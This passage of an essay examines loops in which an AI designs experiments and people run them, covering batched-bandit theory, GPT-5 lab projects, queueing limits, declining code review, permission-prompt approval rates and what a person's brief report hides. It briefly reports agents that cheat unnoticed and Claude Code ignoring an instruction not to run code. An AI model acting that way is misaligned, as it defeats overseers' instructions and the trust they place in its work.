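Clinical trials have this structure because doctors treat groups of patients at the same time. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) was motivated by these trials and studies the case of two treatments. Its method tries both equally often in each round and commits to one as soon as a statistical test shows that it is better. If the test has not found a winner by the final round, the method uses the treatment with the higher average so far, because there is no later round in which to use what further exploring would reveal.

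Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of options. At the end of each round, their method drops the options that are clearly worse than the best one. In the worst case, meaning the set of average scores that is hardest for the method, the regret grows in proportion to

√K × T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

if constants and logarithmic factors are left out. A method that can change its mind after every trial has a worst-case regret of about √(K × T). The table compares the two for 10,000 trials.

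| Rounds (M) | Power of T in the formula | Regret as a multiple of the regret with unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1.2 |

Dividing the formula by √(K × T) gives the last column, T^(1 / (2^(M+1) − 2)). Each extra round roughly halves the power of T in this expression. The number of rounds needed to stay close to the unlimited case therefore grows only as log log T, the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of trials. Going from 10,000 trials to 100 million adds about one round.

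*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* also proves that any method needs at least on the order of log log T rounds to reach nearly the best worst-case regret, even if it chooses the size of each batch as it goes along. In a simulation with three options and 50,000 trials, four rounds came close to a standard method with no limit on rounds. The basic result is older. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) credits a 2013 algorithm with reaching nearly the best worst-case regret in about log log T rounds.

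The rounds in this method should increase in size. For three rounds and 10,000 trials, the formula that Gao and colleagues use for the worst case puts about 190 trials in the first round, 2,500 in the second and 7,300 in the third. A small first round is enough to discard the worst options, and more trials on them would be wasted.

A stricter standard requires more rounds. When the best option is well ahead of the others, a method with unlimited rounds finds it quickly, so the method's regret grows only as log T. Matching that performance takes on the order of log T rounds, or about nine for 10,000 trials, again ignoring constants.

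### When results suggest new options

These results are encouraging for a team choosing among eight known training methods, but they apply only partly to open-ended research. Regret counts every trial of a poor option as a loss, which makes sense when each trial treats a patient. A failed experiment on a model uses computing power and time, but the team may learn more from it than from a success. The theory also assumes many repeated trials of each option, whereas a human-executed loop might run only 50 experiments, most of them once. At that size, the constants left out of the formula could matter more than the number of rounds.

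The most serious difference is that research doesn't start with a complete list of options. If the copy that cheated only when asked also became less honest, the AI might propose an experiment on what the two kinds of training have in common. It would have had no reason to include that experiment in the first batch.

An AI can try to plan for every outcome in advance, but the number of experiments grows quickly. Suppose each experiment has three possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. Three steps taken one after another need three experiments, while covering every possibility in a single round needs 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. A surprising result would still require another round, because the AI can plan only for outcomes it has thought of.

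AUTO-PSYCH is a useful test because its list of theories grew between rounds. The system studied which of two sequences of coin flips people find more random, starting with four theories from the psychology literature, written as small programs. After the first round of data, the AI added at least one new theory before each further experiment and chose questions on which the theories' predictions were expected to differ. Prystawski and colleagues ran the process three times, each with three rounds of 40 participants. Every run produced a theory that fitted the data better than the original four, though in one run the improvement was slight.

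So a few rounds can be enough even when the options are not fixed, at least for a narrow question. Three rounds were enough to predict people's answers well, but they did not settle which explanation was right, because the three runs ended with different theories that made similar predictions. This is a limitation for alignment research, where a team that wants to know whether a fix will work on a new model needs the explanation as well as the prediction.

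AUTO-PSYCH also shows how an AI can get more from each round. After each experiment, the AI looked for where the best theory failed to match the data, wrote improved theories and tested them on the same data. When Prystawski and colleagues removed this step, the system became notably worse at recovering a known theory from simulated answers. An AI in a human-executed loop could do this kind of analysis while it waits for the next results, if people give it the full data and a way to analyse them.

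### Two biology projects with GPT-5

Two larger examples come from biology, and both used GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People carried out the experiments in one, while an automated laboratory did most of the work in the other.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to improve molecular cloning, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria to be copied. In this human-executed loop, scientists carried out GPT-5's changes to the protocol and uploaded the results. People gave GPT-5 no guidance apart from answering clarifying questions.

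The automated project used a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed mixtures intended to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells. Robots mixed the ingredients and measured the protein, while staff prepared and loaded the supplies.

| | Red Queen Bio | Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | People | Robots, with support from staff |
| Rounds | Five for joining the DNA; one for getting it into bacteria | Six |
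| Batch size | 8 to 10 reactions; 13 protocols in the single round | 1,656 to 7,809 mixtures |
| Time per round | One to two days | About a month on average |
| Reported result | 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA | 40% lower cost per gram of protein |

The two results cannot show which arrangement works better, because the tasks and starting points differ. The 79-fold gain is relative to a standard commercial protocol, while the 40% saving is relative to a recent record set by researchers who had already cut the cost. OpenAI also took part in both projects and reported the results itself. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, Miles Wang of OpenAI called the 79-fold gain a novel improvement but not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology.

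Counts of the mixtures in the Ginkgo project vary. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. The project's technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives similar figures for the whole project, but only 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds. On either count, an average round contained several thousand mixtures, hundreds of times as many as a round at Red Queen Bio.

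Automation made the batches far larger but did not shorten the rounds. A Ginkgo mixture usually incubated for 20 hours, and sometimes for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, yet the six rounds took six months. The last three went faster but still took two months. Between rounds, staff adjusted stock solutions because repeated measurements disagreed too much, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA template and the cell extract. A machine-learning team with a fully automated cluster could face similar delays if people still had to repair the data or the evaluation between rounds.

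Those changes also make it hard to say what the rounds themselves contributed. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper that described the previous record. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that the better DNA template and cell extract were introduced at the same time.

At Red Queen Bio, most of the gain came from a single round of experiments on getting DNA into bacteria. That round led to a 36-fold improvement, from a simple change that concentrated the cells before adding the DNA. Five rounds on joining the DNA, with 44 reactions in total, led to a 2.6-fold improvement. The later rounds may have added little to that, because people who ran the best first-round reaction in a separate comparison with a robot measured a 2.39-fold improvement. The 2.6-fold and 2.39-fold figures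 come from different tests, so comparing them is rough.

More rounds may still help. OpenAI says its fixed prompts kept GPT-5 looking for new ideas and limited its ability to refine the good ones, which is where extra rounds should help most. The five rounds also produced the more original result, a reaction using two proteins that OpenAI believes nobody had combined this way in a laboratory method.

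Noise was also a problem. The scientists measured each reaction only once before the best results went into GPT-5's next prompt. When they retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects, and OpenAI suspects that one lucky measurement could keep a whole family of reactions in the search. False leads are a particular danger when rounds are slow, because they can use up the next round too. A team could reserve part of each batch for repeating the previous round's best results. This would leave less room for new ideas but add no delay.

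## Researcher time and the number of experiments people can handle

Repeating the best experiments adds no delay to a round, but somebody still has to launch each repeat and check its result. A team's labour capacity sets the limit on that work:

labour capacity = available human hours / handling time per experiment

Ten people who each work 40 hours a week have 400 hours between them. If the handling time is 2 hours per experiment, they can handle 200 experiments a week, whether the AI proposes 300 or 30,000. Participants in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* spent about 94 hours on an AI's idea, and at that rate the same ten people would finish about four whole research projects a week.

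Extra proposals can even lower the number of experiments completed, because people also spend time on the proposals they reject. Suppose that reading the proposal takes 6 minutes of the 2 hours needed for each experiment. Reading 1,000 proposals would then take the team 100 hours, and the other 300 hours would be enough for only about 158 experiments. Limiting the number of proposals per round would prevent this.

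### Why queues grow before the limit

Proposals start to wait well before a team reaches its full capacity. The simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time from the arrival of a proposal to the end of the work on it:

time in system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

The service time is the average handling time, and utilisation is the share of a researcher's working hours spent on experiments. The table applies the formula to one researcher who works 40 hours a week and needs an average of 2 hours per experiment. The table excludes experiments' running time.

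| Utilisation | Experiments per week | Average time in system, in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 4 |
| 80% | 16 | 10 |
| 90% | 18 | 20 |
| 95% | 19 | 40 |

When a researcher is busy 90% of the time, an experiment that needs two hours of their work takes, on average, two and a half working days to come back. Adding one more experiment a week doubles that time to a full working week.

The formula assumes that one person handles one experiment at a time, and that proposals arrive randomly and independently of one another at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few very long ones, that no proposal leaves the queue unhandled, and that the queue has been running long enough for the averages to settle.

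The team can change some of these assumptions. If every experiment took exactly 2 hours, the average turnaround for a researcher who is busy 90% of the time would drop from 20 hours to 11, which is a good reason to use shared code and a fixed proposal format. Sharing a queue helps even more. If ten researchers, each busy 90% of the time, take proposals from a single queue, the average is about 3.3 hours, because each proposal goes to whoever is free first. But this works only if anyone on the team can run any experiment, and in practice one person often knows a code base much better than the others.

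The model is a poor fit for an AI that waits for the results of one batch before proposing the next. The queue can't keep growing in that case, but the proposals in each batch arrive together. A single researcher needs 16 hours to finish a batch of eight experiments, even if she has nothing else to do. The model is more realistic for a researcher who runs experiments for several projects at once.

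### What faster design can gain

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only one part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

If human execution of experiments takes 60% of a project's time and gets no faster, instant AI design speeds up the whole project by at most 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times. A ten-week project would still take at least six weeks.

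Making design ten times faster already achieves most of that gain, with a speed-up of 1.56, so further improvements in the AI's speed add little. Making design instant and also halving the time people take would give a speed-up of 3.3.

The law assumes the team runs the same experiments either way. If an AI's designs made half the experiments unnecessary, the human part would shrink too, and the project could exceed the 1.67 limit. This is possible, but the record of AI proposals so far gives little reason to expect it.

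Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts a similar limit in the company's own work. If people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck. Once Claude can run experiments, people will have to decide which ones are worth running. A human-executed loop needs people both to choose the experiments and to run them.

### Choosing among the proposals

Researchers can save time by running only some of the proposals. In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) built this choice into a system for economics research. An AI proposed questions that a given dataset might answer, a researcher picked one, and the AI carried out the analysis and wrote the paper. Over 14 runs, the AI proposed 79 questions and the researcher chose 14.

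Zhu and Wang also found that the AI wasted less of the reader's time when it first received a description of the dataset's variables, gaps and basic statistics. With that description, 87% of its questions were feasible, compared with 41% when it knew only the dataset's name and the general field. Two researchers judged feasibility, which meant only that the variables existed, the design suited the data and the system's methods could answer the question. A machine-learning team could give its AI a similar inventory of models, datasets and evaluation code. The AI might then propose fewer nonexistent datasets like those that executors had to replace in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*.

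Screening out impossible proposals is easier than finding the best of the rest. Reviewers' scores for AI-generated ideas before they were carried out had almost no correlation with the scores afterwards, so a team that runs the most promising fifth of its proposals may do little better than one that picks a fifth at random. Selection keeps the workload within capacity, but there is little evidence that it improves the average experiment.

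### Implementing an experiment or pressing the button

People can also spend less time on each experiment if a coding assistant writes the code, and even less if they don't read the code. The handling times below are invented.

| What the person does | Hours per experiment | Experiments per week for ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the code | 8 | 50 |
| Has an assistant write the code, then reads it | 2 | 200 |
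| Launches code without reading it | 0.1 | 4,000 |

Most teams would run out of computing power long before 4,000 experiments a week.

Someone who implements an experiment has to understand it. While writing the script for the cheating experiment, the researcher would discover that some of the "honest" solutions fail their tests, or that the proposal doesn't specify a model to grade the answers. If she only runs finished code, she provides little more than account access, and waiting for her delays the experiment. She can still refuse a proposal that looks wrong on paper, but she doesn't know whether the code does what the proposal describes, which removes much of the safety case for involving her.

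Having people read the assistant's code is a reasonable middle course if they really do it. Software companies have already started producing code much faster, and their experience suggests that people then read it less thoroughly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

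The company reached its target after ten months. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average monthly pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably accounts for only part of this. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Other methods gave smaller figures, and developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

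The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times because it also had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the typical pull request was also longer.

| Share of pull requests that received | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
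| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People's capacity for careful review seems to have been fixed. When more work arrived, the excess went to quick approvals and automated reviewers.

This did no obvious damage. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects that take longer to surface. Errors may also be harder to notice in experiments than in products, because users complain when a feature breaks, but a faulty experiment can produce a plausible number that nobody questions.

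Open-source AI projects show a similar decline. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of changed code in projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other pull requests. This does not prove that reviewers were less attentive, since some of the extra code may have needed no comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, but warns that project maintainers may have looked at them without leaving a trace.

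The cause seems to be the volume of code more than leniency towards AI. At the company, pull requests labelled as AI-written got slightly more human comments than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. In the open-source projects, AI-assisted pull requests were less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor. A team that runs an AI's experiments should therefore expect the same problem whenever it raises its output, whether people or AI write the code.

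Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit that would distinguish the two kinds of executor. The people responsible for a piece of research explain its design, its code and the decisions behind it to an independent examiner, without help from AI. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often nobody can. If they fail, work that depends on the research stops until they understand it.

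Auditing every experiment would use up the time the assistant saved, but auditing a random sample might be enough to reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of experiments would fail an audit, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if f is 25% and 90 if f is 5%. No AI company has tried such audits yet, so it is unclear how reliably examiners could tell real understanding from last-minute study.

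### What approval rates show about attention

Anthropic has published figures on how often people approve an AI's actions when they review them one at a time. In manual mode, its programming tool Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

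The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. The figures also exclude every command for which a user had already turned off the prompts. By 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed all prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

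Measuring whether people pay attention to permission prompts requires a command they should reject, so Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session of a study with a clearly dangerous command. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

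This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, though it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who had seen 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. It had conceded in the earlier article that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

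Users treated plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval before starting work. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, so the figure doesn't mean that users would catch a dangerous plan. It does suggest that people engage more with one decision about a whole piece of work than with a long series of small ones. An experiment proposal is much closer to a plan than to a single command, which is a point in favour of the human-executed loop. The advantage disappears if the researcher reviews the proposal carefully but then clicks through the 60 commands that carry it out.

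Consulting the user more often can lower an agent's performance. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, told a research agent built on a small model, GPT-5-mini, to consult its user before every action. Its average score on ten research tasks fell from 0.39 to 0.24. The "user" was an automatic reply telling the agent to continue, so the test measured the effect of the interruptions without the benefit of good advice.

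### Whether researchers want the job

Labour capacity includes only the hours that people are willing to give. If the ten researchers each set aside one day a week for the AI's experiments and spend the rest on their own research, capacity falls from 200 experiments a week to 40.

An able researcher has good reasons to refuse even that, since she has ideas of her own and her reputation depends on them. The loop also leaves her the work where people have the least advantage over AI. According to Anthropic, Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still well behind them at choosing goals. Most automated research systems divide the work the other way round, and a review by Emami and colleagues found that people usually set the goals and check the results.

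A researcher's time is also worth more than it used to be, because she could spend it directing agents. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who spends a day typing in an experiment that an AI designed could have spent it supervising several agents, though she might not have supervised them very well. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda, reports that some researchers already struggle to manage a handful of agents and fail to notice when the agents cheat.

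Plenty of research already depends on people who carry out someone else's ideas, including research engineers, laboratory technicians and many doctoral students. They usually get something in return, such as pay, training, a share of the credit or a colleague who can explain why the experiment matters. An AI can offer explanations, but the employer has to provide the rest. Researchers who think autonomous agents are dangerous might also accept duller work to avoid using them.

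There is little direct evidence of how researchers feel about working for an AI. The dropout rate in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* can't be used to measure this, because the participants didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the ideas they were given.

Delegating the hands-on work can also hurt morale. One employee quoted by Anthropic described good days when nothing they did seemed to matter, and bad days when everything broke and they no longer understood their own work. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of model-driven research, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. Both were describing work that AI mostly carries out. People who write the code for AI-designed experiments would at least keep their skills and know what they had run.

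Motivation also affects how carefully people work. A researcher who finds a proposal pointless is more likely to let an assistant write the code and then run it without reading it. One remedy is to let researchers choose the proposals that interest them from each batch. The team would probably lose little, because attempts to pick the most promising proposals are unreliable anyway.

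## What the AI does not learn when a person reports the results

A researcher who finds a proposed experiment interesting may spend two days getting it to work and still report the outcome in one line. The AI then has to design its next experiment from that line. A research agent that ran the same experiment itself could use the whole history of the run.

### One failed run in both arrangements

Suppose the invented experiment has shown that training on cheating solutions makes a model less honest. As a remedy, the AI proposes ending each cheating solution in the training data with a sentence that admits the cheat. A model that learns to cheat openly might stay honest elsewhere. The baseline is a copy of the model trained on the same solutions without the admissions.

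The first launch runs out of memory. The researcher cuts the maximum length of a training example from 1,024 tokens to 512, and the second launch finishes without an error. But the admission comes at the end of each example, so the shorter limit removes most of them. The new model answers 27% of the test questions falsely, compared with 26% for the baseline. The researcher tells the AI that the idea did not beat the baseline.

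| Evidence from the run | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Error trace: the first launch ran out of memory | Something had to change before the run could finish |
| Code difference: the length limit fell from 1,024 to 512 | Long examples have lost their endings |
| Loss curve: almost identical to the baseline's | The two models saw almost the same data |
| Sample outputs: the new model cheats without admitting it | It never learned the admissions |
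| Final score: 27% against 26% | Either the idea or the run was bad |

An autonomous agent would have all five rows, though it might still overlook the cause. When a person runs the experiment, the AI has only a vague version of the last row, so it can't tell whether a bad idea or a bug caused the failure.

A rough calculation shows what this costs. Suppose 30% of the AI's ideas would beat the baseline in a correct run, and 30% of runs, whatever the idea, contain a bug that ruins the result. Bad ideas never beat the baseline. The share of runs that fail is then

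0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

where the first term covers the runs with a bug and the second covers correct runs of bad ideas. Bugs are present in 0.3 / 0.79 ≈ 38% of the failures. If the AI knows which runs had a bug, it can repeat those and drop the other failed ideas. If it knows only that a run failed, the idea behind it has a 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.79 ≈ 11% chance of being good, and the AI has to treat all the failures alike. Dropping them all would throw away 30% of its good ideas.

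### What goes missing from a short report

Failed attempts are usually the first thing a person leaves out, because a researcher who has got a run to work has little reason to mention the ones that crashed. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a record of earlier attempts helps AI agents that improve training programs. One of the tasks, Parameter Golf, is to train a language model that predicts text as well as possible. The code and model together must stay under 16 megabytes, and training and evaluation may each take at most ten minutes on eight graphics processors.

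Ten agents worked on the task in parallel, each on a different part of the program. In the normal version, they could read a record of earlier trials that included the hypotheses, code changes, scores, timings and crash reasons. In the comparison, they got only the best score so far. Over 200 trials, the agents improved the program 16 times with the record and three times without it. The prediction error fell from 1.0810 to 1.0731 with the record and to 1.0774 without it.

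One reason was that the best program already used nearly all the time allowed for evaluation. Agents without the record could not know this, and 61.5% of their trials hit the time limit, compared with 19.0% for agents with the record. The comparison probably exaggerates how much information an AI would lose when a person runs its experiments, since a researcher would normally report the score of every completed experiment. Ning and colleagues also ran each version only once.

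Their logs include a trial that scored well but failed because its file was 2,056 bytes too large. Because the record gave both the score and the excess size, an agent could free the space, and a later trial of the same idea met the limit with a slightly better score. If a person had reported only that the trial broke the size limit, the AI would have had much less reason to continue with the idea.

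When a person reports the results, the AI also misses the intermediate outputs. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful these outputs are in a search for better harnesses. A harness is the program around a language model that controls what information the model stores and receives. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed harnesses for sorting texts into categories, such as matching a case description to a criminal charge. The experiment had three versions, each with a different kind of feedback after each test. In all three, Claude could read the code of earlier harnesses.

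| Feedback to the AI | Median accuracy of its harnesses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full execution traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The traces recorded the prompts, the model's outputs and every change to what the harness had stored. When the AI had these traces, its median harness was better than the best one it found with either other kind of feedback. The summaries made almost no difference, which suggests that an AI relying on a person's two-line comments may learn little from them. However, a language model wrote these summaries, and a researcher who knows what the AI is trying to find out might write better ones. Lee and colleagues compared the three kinds of feedback on only one type of task.

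Unreported changes are harder to notice because the final report can look complete without mentioning them. Executors in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* recorded their changes because the study required it. The researcher in the invented case had no such instruction, and she didn't mention the shorter length limit because she saw it as a way to fit the run into memory, not as a change to the experiment.

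Finally, the AI does not learn about hunches that the person running the experiment leaves out of her report. She may have noticed that the loss curve looked oddly familiar and meant to check it, but never did. That suspicion would have been more useful to the AI than the score.

### When running the code adds little

Feedback from running code is not always so valuable. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 real bugs from public software projects to fix. In one version, the agents could run tests and scripts without limit. In another, they were told not to, and the software that most tests needed was missing. The table shows the percentage of bugs that two commercial agents fixed in each set of 100.

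| Agent and set of bugs | Without running code | With unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SWE-bench Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, SWE-bench Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, SWE-bench Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, SWE-bench Verified | 73 | 75 |

The average difference was 1.25 percentage points, and none of the four differences was statistically significant. Claude Code also took about half as long when it did not run code. It sometimes ignored the instruction not to run code, so Lin and colleagues repeated one test with the commands blocked. It then fixed 63 bugs, compared with 67 when it could run code freely. With only 100 bugs in each set, the tests could easily have missed a real advantage of a few points.

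Running code helped so little partly because the agents could find most of the faults by reading. Even without running anything, they chose a correct file to edit more than 95% of the time, and more than half of the attempts needed only one edit. The tests the agents chose to run also caught few of the remaining mistakes, and between 81% and 100% of the failed attempts had passed them.

Earlier work had found hints of the same thing on easier problems. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes QualityFlow, in which a language model works through a program step by step and predicts whether it will pass its tests. These predictions had precision and recall of at least 98% on a set of short Python problems. In another system, Self-Collaboration, a model that simulated the code's execution without running it did almost as well as a real compiler.

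These results don't contradict those of Ning and Lee. An agent can read a bug's cause in the code, but the effect of a training method depends on how a network changes during training. An AI that writes an experiment's code for a person to launch may therefore lose little by not testing the code first, though it still needs the record of what happened during training.

### Knowledge that written instructions leave out

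Some of what an executor knows would not appear even in a complete log. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), the sociologist Harry Collins credits the idea of tacit knowledge to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone may recognise a friend in a crowd but be unable to describe the face well enough for a stranger to find them.

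In an earlier study, *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins followed the spread of a new gas laser, the TEA laser, from the Canadian defence laboratory that had announced it in 1970. He interviewed physicists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

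One missing detail was how long a wire could be. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode too long, and its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode, so they built a frame too.

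Written instructions could also be misleadingly exact. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the electrodes had to be made very precisely. A British group could not make them to that standard. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape, an American one used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. An AI's proposal could cause the same trouble if it specified a learning rate to three digits when any similar value would work.

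Part of the missing information could have been put into words, but the laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything more. Even openness was not enough, because the builders did not know which details mattered. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser and could not get it to work.

Physicists could have written down the wire's maximum length once they understood the problem, but until then nobody knew that the length belonged in the instructions. Software makes this kind of omission easier to avoid because it can record everything, whether or not anyone thinks it matters. An automatic record of a training run can include its code, data, settings and software versions, which is far more than a physicist could write down about a laser, but judgement is harder to pass on than these details.

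| What goes missing | How it could reach the AI |
|---|---|
| Crashes and abandoned runs | An automatic log |
| Loss curves and sample outputs | An automatic log |
| Changes to code and settings | An automatic comparison of the two versions |
| Reasons for the changes | A note from the researcher |
| A suspicion that something looks wrong | A note, though she may be unable to say what prompted it |
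| A practised sense of what to check next | Only indirectly, through many examples of what she checked |

The last row may matter less than it did for the lasers. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about failed training runs and may already have some of this judgement, but they can use it only if they have access to the run.

### Advice without a view of the bench

The best measurement of AI advice to people doing physical experiments is a randomised trial in biology, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the others could use only the internet.

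Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The clearest benefits were in getting started and making partial progress. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the trial tracked.

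The study by Hong and colleagues resembles one half of the human-executed loop, in which an AI advises on an experiment it can't observe. The models' only information about the lab work was what participants typed or photographed, and 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text, which fits Collins's findings about lasers.

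No group in the trial had an AI that could watch them work, so the trial can't show how much watching would have helped. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, which a camera would not have prevented.

Novices are also a weak proxy for researchers. A novice may not recognise bad advice or know which symptom to describe, whereas a machine-learning researcher can usually do both. The trial used models from mid-2025, with two newer ones added late, and its tasks needed manual skills that computing research does not. The participants were also working towards fixed goals, and no AI was using their results to design the next experiment. The trial is a good reason not to assume that strong test scores make an AI's advice useful in practice, but it provides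 little evidence about how often a researcher's report would mislead the AI.

### Returning more than the result

The easiest remedy is to record each run automatically and give the AI the whole record, along with the differences between the code it expected and the code that ran. After the initial set-up, this takes almost none of the researcher's time. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a suitable set of files for an automated system. The set includes the source of any copied code, reports on each attempt to repair the program, the results of the main and control experiments, and execution traces. A human team could store its runs in the same way.

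Such a record can be too long for the AI to read at once. In the largest setting that Lee and colleagues studied, one evaluation could produce 10 million tokens. Their AI searched the files and opened a median of 82 before each round of proposals. A team could give its AI read-only access to a copy of the logs, so that it could search them but not launch anything.

Logs don't record why someone made a change, so the researcher still has to mark her changes on the proposal and give her reasons. She could also say whether she thinks the run was a fair test of the idea. *EvoCast* (2026), an automated system that designs forecasting models, similarly stores crashes and build errors as engineering failures and counts only valid runs as evidence about an idea. That rule alone would not have caught the missing admissions, because the second launch finished without an error, but a required look at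 ten training examples probably would have caught them.

A fixed format may also make reports easier to use. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that converts raw traces into labelled types of failure before an AI reads them. On one set of programming tasks, a small model with 20 billion parameters achieved the same gains as Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that good labels can make up for a weaker proposer, but it doesn't show that labels are better than raw traces, because the comparison changed the model and not the format. Summaries helped little in the harness search, so it would be safer to send the labels with the traces than instead of them.

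Even a full record may not contain the measurement that would explain a failure. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), AI agents wrote programs for simulated flying robots that handle objects. The agents succeeded in 48.3% of cases when they could read the execution trace of a failed attempt, and in 75% when they could also write a short program to look from another angle or test a suspected cause by touching something. An AI whose experiments are run by a person could make similar requests, for example for ten sample outputs or a rerun with one setting restored. Each might take the researcher only five minutes, but if a request arrives after she has gone home, the AI won't get the result until the next day.

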